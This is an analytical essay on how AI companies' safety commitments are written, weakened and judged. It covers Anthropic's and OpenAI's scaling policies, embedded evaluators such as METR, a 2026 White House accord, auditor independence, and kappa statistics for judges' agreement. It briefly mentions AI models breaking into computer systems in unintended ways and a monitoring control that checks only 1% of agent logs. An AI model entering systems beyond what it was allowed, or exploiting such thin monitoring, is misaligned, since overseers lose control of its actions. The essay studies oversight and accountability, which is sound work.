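OpenAI can also relax the requirements in its Preparedness Framework if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) describes the clause that allows this, which OpenAI added in April 2025. To use it, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

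With an exit in place, a critic has more to prove.

| Form of the promise | Example | What a critic must show |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | "We will pause if our safeguards fall short" | The safeguards fell short and the company carried on |
| With an exit | Anthropic's 2025 policy, OpenAI's framework | The same, and also that the exit wasn't open or that the company skipped one of its steps |
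| Triggered by what rivals do | Anthropic's 2026 policy | Anthropic had clear evidence that it was ahead, or strong evidence that its rivals were safe, and still didn't delay as promised |

Suppose a rival releases a model that can help people make biological weapons, with only weak filters, and OpenAI then loosens its own filters. If OpenAI announces this, an outside critic will find it hard to judge whether the two companies' safeguards were "comparable" and how much the overall risk rose. If OpenAI says nothing, it has broken its framework whatever the rival did. The requirement to announce is therefore the easiest part of the clause to check, provided somebody notices the weaker filters.

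Anthropic widened the exception that let it relax its own requirements. Williams and Freund note that in 2023 the exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy, it applied if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. In 2026 Anthropic replaced strict requirements that it could lower if rivals were careless with looser ones that it will raise if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. The evidence a critic would need is therefore harder to get, because it concerns what Anthropic knew about other companies' unreleased models.

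In February 2026, Anthropic used its ordinary power to amend the policy instead of using its exit. The exit would have required it to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate, while an amendment needed only the board's approval and a new document on its website. OpenAI's conditions have the same weakness, because they restrain the company only until it changes the clause.

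### Are other companies doing the same?

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. A third-party review found that the leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols", according to the 7 July summary of Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

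The summary doesn't name the reviewer, describe the method or give any figures, so readers can't tell whether the review was the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute grades AI companies. The summary is also weak evidence about how many promises companies have weakened or why. Anyone counting carefully would have to separate promises that a company deleted from those it made conditional or moved into another document, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they wrote separate frameworks for California. They would also have to check whether each change was made "quietly", since Anthropic announced its rewrite on its own website.

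The institute's index grades how good a company's practices are. The AI Downside reports that in the 2025 edition, no company got better than a C+ overall or better than a D for its planning for human-level AI. A company could weaken a promise and still get a better grade because it had started publishing more, and a low grade doesn't show that a company has weakened or broken one.

### Does precision defeat itself?

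Anthropic's own records give a good deal of support to the argument that precise promises are futile because companies rewrite them as soon as they become inconvenient. Anthropic lists every version of its policy on one page, and several clauses became less demanding at about the time they would have started to bind.

| Date | What changed | What was happening | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
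| October 2024 | The interval between full rounds of testing went from three months to six | Anthropic had just finished a round three days late | Rushed tests are worse tests |
| March 2025 | It dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below | It activated ASL-3 two months later | Thresholds don't fall neatly into levels |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | It activated ASL-3 that month | Few employees could steal a model, and theft wasn't the main danger |
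| February 2026 | It removed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher | Two weeks earlier, it had found this threshold increasingly hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6 | Fixed capability levels had proved ambiguous |

Each reason is plausible, and the last change probably spared Anthropic little work. The old rule at that threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about the risks from a model with bad goals. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered much of the same material. But all four reasons led to a weaker clause at a convenient time, which should make readers suspicious. Anthropic has also tightened some clauses, such as in April 2026, when it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports.

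Precise clauses can also be gamed. A company that must pause when a model scores 80% on a test has a reason to choose a harder test, or to put less effort into getting the model to perform well. Anthropic tried to prevent this in version 2.2 by requiring itself to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. The rule seems to have worked in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution without being sure that its new model needed it.

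That episode counts against the idea that precision is the problem. ASL-3 was the most detailed standard in the policy, and Anthropic met it, though only after narrowing it. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests. It abandoned ASL-4, which was vague. The difficulty of complying seems to have decided the matter. Anthropic could meet ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", but it thought the higher levels might be impossible to meet without help from others. This is only one company's experience, but it gives no reason to think that a vaguer promise to pause would have survived.

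Changes to precise clauses are also easier to see. Anyone can compile the table above from published documents because the old clauses contained numbers and definitions to compare with the new ones. If Anthropic had promised to test its models "regularly", nobody could have found that it was three days late, and it would not have needed to change the interval. Google's removal of its weapons clause made news because the clause had been specific. The Asilomar principles have needed no such revision since 2017, but it is hard to name a decision that any signatory had to make differently because of them.

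Precision makes rewriting more likely, because a company can't quietly reinterpret an exact clause and has to change it in public. That helps anyone trying to judge the company, but it is much less use to someone who was counting on the promised pause.

### Making a promise harder to withdraw

How well the public can track changes depends on the change log. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". The entry for version 3.0, the most important change, describes the update as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement, which explains the new structure at length but never uses the word "pause". Anthropic's page offers marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0.

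A strict reader could call this a small breach of the old clause, since the log itself records no particular difference. Anthropic could answer that the linked summary is part of the record, that a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be unreadable, and that it explained the change of approach in the new policy's introduction. The log for version 3.4 is a better model. There Anthropic lists five changes with reasons, including the unflattering change that it now has to share its fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, instead of sharing them with all regular-clearance staff as it did before.

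If an AI company had to wait three months before weakening a safeguard, employees, customers and legislators could object while the old rule still applied. Anthropic's old promise to publish "before any changes take effect" set no minimum notice, so the company could announce version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day it took effect. California's SB 53 lets a company publish a material change up to 30 days afterwards. By contrast, a state that wants to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice and explain why. An AI company might object that it sometimes has to act quickly for the sake of safety, but the rule could exempt changes that make the policy stricter.

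A company could also promise that each model will be held to the policy in force when its training began. Suppose a company starts training a model in January, when its policy forbids releasing such a model without a certain safeguard. In March the safeguard isn't ready, so the company deletes the requirement, and in April it releases the model. Critics can complain about the deletion, but the release complies with the current policy. If the company had made that promise, the release would be a clear violation. Neither version 2.2 nor version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy includes such a promise.

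The drafters would have to define when training starts, because companies keep improving a model long after its first training run and could claim that a renamed version was new. They could use the start date of the first run and have an outside evaluator record it. They would also have to make both rules apply to changes in the rules themselves, or a company could delete the notice period and then the safeguard. Anthropic loosened its notice clause from "before" to "prior to or on" in the same rewrite that removed the promise to pause.

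## Who can decide whether a principle was violated, and would they agree?

Even if nobody can withdraw a promise, somebody has to decide whether the company has kept it. A court can do this only if somebody has the right to sue. Otherwise, the main candidates are the company itself, watchdog groups, evaluators who work inside the company, and auditors that a government requires the company to use.

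### Four possible judges

| Judge | Access | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything | None | Complete, including the power to stay silent |
| Watchdog groups | Public documents, leaks and companies' answers to questions | Usually high, though many campaign for stricter rules | Complete, within the law of libel |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal tools and records, on terms agreed with the company | Partial, because the company invites them | Wide, but the company can redact |
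| Auditors required by law | Whatever they need to reach an opinion | The law sets a standard, but the company usually pays | A formal opinion, with most of the evidence kept private |

Companies sometimes acknowledge violations of their own rules. Hewlett-Packard found that its chief executive had violated its code, and Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. Companies are much less likely to acknowledge a violation when the wording is open to argument. OpenAI called its safeguard clause ambiguous and then chose the reading under which it had complied.

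Watchdog groups can publish what they like but depend on others for facts. The Future of Life Institute (2025) sent AI companies a questionnaire asking whether outsiders had tested their models before release. OpenAI answered that testers including METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes had worked on its o3 model, and that outside assessors had received early versions as well as the final candidates. The Future of Life Institute could compare this answer with OpenAI's published report on o3, but it had no way to find out what the testers had asked for and been refused.

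The best-developed example of auditing required by law is in finance. Companies that sell shares to the American public must have their accounts audited, yet they hire and pay the auditors themselves. In *Who Watches the Watchers?*, Lee and Crenshaw, then both members of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), quote the law professor Lynn Stout as saying that people who can choose their own watchdog are "not going to choose the toughest animal around". The SEC therefore requires auditors to be independent. Munter (2022), then its acting chief accountant, explained that the test is whether a reasonable investor would consider the auditor impartial. An auditor who sincerely feels impartial can still fail it, for instance by having a financial stake in the client.

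Governments can also review models themselves, but they don't always publish the criteria. In a September 2026 letter to President Trump, released by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition complained that the government's new voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models was confidential. If outsiders don't know what the reviewers are looking for, they learn very little from a company's statement that its model passed.

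The European Union has been more open about how it interprets its own rules. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assign four responsibilities for managing serious risks, one of which is "risk assurance". *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, mainly interprets that one measure. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the measure's purpose, and turns the result into a checklist. A company can read this detailed interpretation before anyone accuses it of a breach. Google and PauseAI had nothing similar to consult when they disagreed about the Seoul commitments.

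### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are the newest of the four, and two leading companies now have them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access much like an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
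|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Internal tools, company equipment and a workspace | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish independently |
| What the company can do to a report | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

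Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

METR has the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. It used this right to disclose the heavy redactions in its October assessment, adding that it had been free to share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

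That is a reasonable compromise if the public only wants to know whether a trusted expert is worried. It works less well for a dispute over a clause. For example, judging whether Anthropic has doubled its rate of progress requires commercially sensitive figures, and readers who can't see them have to trust METR's verdict.

It is also unclear whether METR is supposed to judge compliance. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he said their role would be "to verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", to report incidents, and to help assess whether models were aligned. In its October announcement, Anthropic instead said that METR would publish "the results of its risk assessments", and that evaluators would share their conclusions about the risks involved in building Anthropic's models.

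Judging whether a company broke its policy is different from judging whether its model is dangerous, and the answers can differ. A company can break a promise without endangering anyone, for example by finishing its tests three days late, and it can keep every promise in a weak policy while building something very dangerous. When METR agrees with Anthropic that a model poses a low risk, that doesn't show that Anthropic followed its policy, and a finding of high risk wouldn't show that Anthropic broke it.

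METR's published reviews mostly assess risk, but they sometimes come close to judging compliance, as when METR considered whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold for automated research. An earlier case shows that a reviewer can have influence without the authority to rule on anything. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, METR read five passages left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. After its first review criticised the report's argument, METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR published both versions of its review and explained the differences.

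At OpenAI, who can decide whether a principle was violated depends on the scope each assessor has agreed to. In an earlier account of its outside testing, OpenAI described asking independent laboratories to use their own methods to assess a particular capability, such as hacking. A laboratory with that task could report that a model was good at hacking, but it would have no reason to say whether OpenAI had then applied the safeguards its framework requires. The new agreements could easily include that question, and adding it would probably do more to address the Midas Project's complaints than any extra access.

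### Are the evaluators independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, first because METR is too close to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at these companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of their staff. SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the independence standard for accountants. The other objections are that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR.

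Close ties don't prove bias, and METR has criticised Anthropic in public, including for understating how much its research had accelerated. But a test like the SEC's depends on how the relationship would look to a reasonable outsider, and being open about a conflict doesn't remove it. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Friendships are harder to write a rule about, especially in a field where most experts know one another.

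The point about revocable authority is harder to answer. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But those examiners work for the government, so unlike METR, they can't be sent away by the company they examine and can order it to change what it is doing. METR does have the advantage of publishing its reports, whereas American examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential, so the public rarely learns what they found.

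### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which makes outside scrutiny one of its main promises. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out, "super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred term for AI. The text is two pages long, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and contains four promises. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes the wording of the first two. Each company will:

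1. "implement robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models", and to ensure that they don't break into or otherwise enter computer systems "in unintended ways";
2. "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems;
3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work as intended;
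4. give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this and receiving the reports.

The accord had no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December after its AI task force met with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five new commitments. The table applies the six questions to both texts.

| Question | Accord of 29 September | Commitments of 3 December |
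|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Six named companies | The same six |
| What must they do? | Set up four layers of controls and audits | Form a safety team, hire an external auditor, announce a roadmap for technical controls, adopt minimum internal standards, and aim to hold a board committee meeting |
| What triggers the duty? | Training and deploying frontier models | Nothing further |
| By when? | No date | 31 December 2026 for the team, auditor and roadmap, and 31 January 2027 for the standards and the meeting |
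| What evidence would show a breach? | A missing layer, but "robust" is vague | A missing team, auditor, roadmap or set of standards |
| Who decides? | Nobody | Nobody |

The December dates make the promises easier to check. The roadmap will be the easiest item to check, because a company has to announce it and anyone can look for the announcement on 1 January. Outsiders may need the company's help to confirm the team and the auditor. The promise about the board committee is the weakest, because a company only has to aim to hold a meeting, so one that tried and failed would still have kept the promise.

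Anthropic and OpenAI could argue that they hired their auditors weeks ago, because the accord allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor. That would be fair under the September text, but the December commitment mentions only an external auditor, so a strict reader could question whether a team of risk researchers counts as one. Stan also notes that the auditors have no set date to finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive no report for two years and still meet the deadline.

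The words "as intended" cause a less obvious problem. The accord's auditor has to assess whether a company's controls do what the company intends, and the company may intend very little. Suppose its only control is a weekly search of 1% of its agents' logs. An auditor could truthfully report that the search runs as intended, even though no one checks the other 99%. The minimum standards due in January may not help much, because they are "internal" too.

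The signatories' promise to have controls "to ensure" that their models don't break into other people's systems can be read in two ways. It could mean that any break-in violates the promise, or only that a company must have controls meant to prevent break-ins, in which case one break-in doesn't show that it had none. Three of the six signatories had disclosed incidents of roughly this kind before they signed, as Mascellino describes, so somebody will probably need to choose between the readings.

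Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. In one of her examples, a firm helps design a company's controls and later gives them a favourable report. American rules on financial audits generally forbid auditors to check their own work, but the accord has no such rule. The article discloses that Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but her list of omissions is easy to confirm.

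Nobody has the job of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered. Duball also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thought only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

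Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If he gave the board authority to interpret the accord, it could settle what "robust" and "independent" mean, and its rulings would help even without penalties. The accord already improves on the 2023 White House commitments, which did not provide for anyone to inspect the companies and judge whether their controls worked.

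### Measuring whether judges agree

Suppose a company appoints a qualified, independent auditor with full access and the right to publish everything. Her verdict would be worth much less if an equally good auditor would have reached the opposite one.

Disagreement can come from the facts, the text or a borderline case. On the facts, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. The disagreement over OpenAI's safeguard clause came from the text. Researchers can measure overall disagreement by giving several judges the same rules and cases and counting how often they agree.

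A simple percentage can mislead, because two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that the judges achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Say two judges each consider 100 cases and each find a breach in half of them.

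| | Judge B finds a breach | Judge B finds no breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A finds a breach** | 40 | 10 |
| **Judge A finds no breach** | 10 | 40 |

They agree in 80 cases out of 100. With random verdicts, they would have agreed on a breach about 25 times and on no breach about 25 times, so the expected agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

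Correcting for chance agreement matters most when breaches are rare. If two judges each find 10 breaches in 100 cases but never pick the same case, they still agree 80% of the time, because both find no breach in the other 80. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is about −0.1. Reporting only the 80% would make the judges look fairly consistent, even though they disagreed on every case where either found a breach.

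The scoring of the 2023 White House commitments gives a rough idea of how often judges would agree about company promises. The two scorers agreed 75.6% of the time, and guessing would have produced about 50%, so their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was about 0.51. On a widely used scale, that is "moderate" agreement (0.41 to 0.60), one level below "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80). Two strangers judging private conduct by criteria they hadn't helped to write might well agree less.

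### Judging models against published rules

The larger studies of agreement concern a different kind of rule, the kind some AI companies publish to describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, includes rules on when to refuse a request and how to handle a controversial topic. Researchers can test such a document cheaply by collecting thousands of answers from a model and asking judges whether each one complies.

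*Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for requests that model specs handle badly. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two legitimate values. For instance, a user might ask for a pricing plan that would raise profits by charging poorer districts more. The researchers gave the requests to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the models' answers diverged significantly on over 70,000 of them.

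They then checked the answers of OpenAI's models against the Model Spec, using three language models from different companies as judges. The judges' agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for three or more judges. If breaches and compliant answers were equally common, that would mean any two judges agreed about 71% of the time. All three had the same rules and the same answers, so missing evidence can't explain their disagreements.

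The study also found that divergence between models was a good indicator of problems in the rules. Cases where every tested OpenAI model broke the Model Spec were five to thirteen times as common on requests where models diverged. When all of a company's models fail on the same request, a likely explanation is that the rules conflict or don't give a clear answer.

The researchers chose hard cases on purpose, so a kappa of 0.42 isn't a general estimate of how clear the Model Spec is. Judges would presumably agree more often about ordinary requests. The judges were also language models, which may misread a rule that a careful lawyer would understand, or agree for bad reasons because similar training gave them the same habits.

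*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own published rules. It used each developer's models to judge the results, because a company's model should at least satisfy the company's own judge. Often it didn't, and compliance rates differed by up to 20% between developers. A company can hardly blame such failures on a hostile reading of its rules, but a model may also pass simply because the judge is lenient.

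Disagreement of this kind can be partly resolved. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues tested two methods borrowed from law, using a panel of language models as interpreters and 5,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. One method was to rewrite the rules on which the models disagreed, as a legislature might. The other was to tell the models how to interpret a rule, much as settled principles of interpretation guide courts. Each method made the panel's judgments significantly more consistent.

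All three studies cover judgments of what a model wrote, not how a company behaved. A judge can read a model's self-contained answer in a minute, but a dispute about a company may depend on emails, test results and what executives expected at the time. Agreement about conduct could therefore be much lower than 0.42 for a clause such as "strict safety and control measures", though it would be close to perfect for one such as "publish a framework by the Paris summit". Only a few disputes about companies arise each year, too few to calculate a reliable kappa.

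AI companies could still use this method. Before adopting a clause, a company could write twenty short invented cases, some easy and some borderline, and ask two outside evaluators to judge them separately. If the evaluators disagreed about a case like that of GPT-5.3-Codex, the company could fix the wording before it had a model to release and a reason to prefer one answer. METR, which already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo Research, which works with OpenAI, could judge the cases.

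People would still disagree about some violations however much the principles were redrafted, just as appeal judges often split on hard cases. A split decision still ends the dispute in court, because the losing side has to accept the majority's verdict and later judges usually follow it. Two evaluators who disagree about whether an AI company kept its promise have no similar way to settle it, and the company can keep citing whichever one it prefers.
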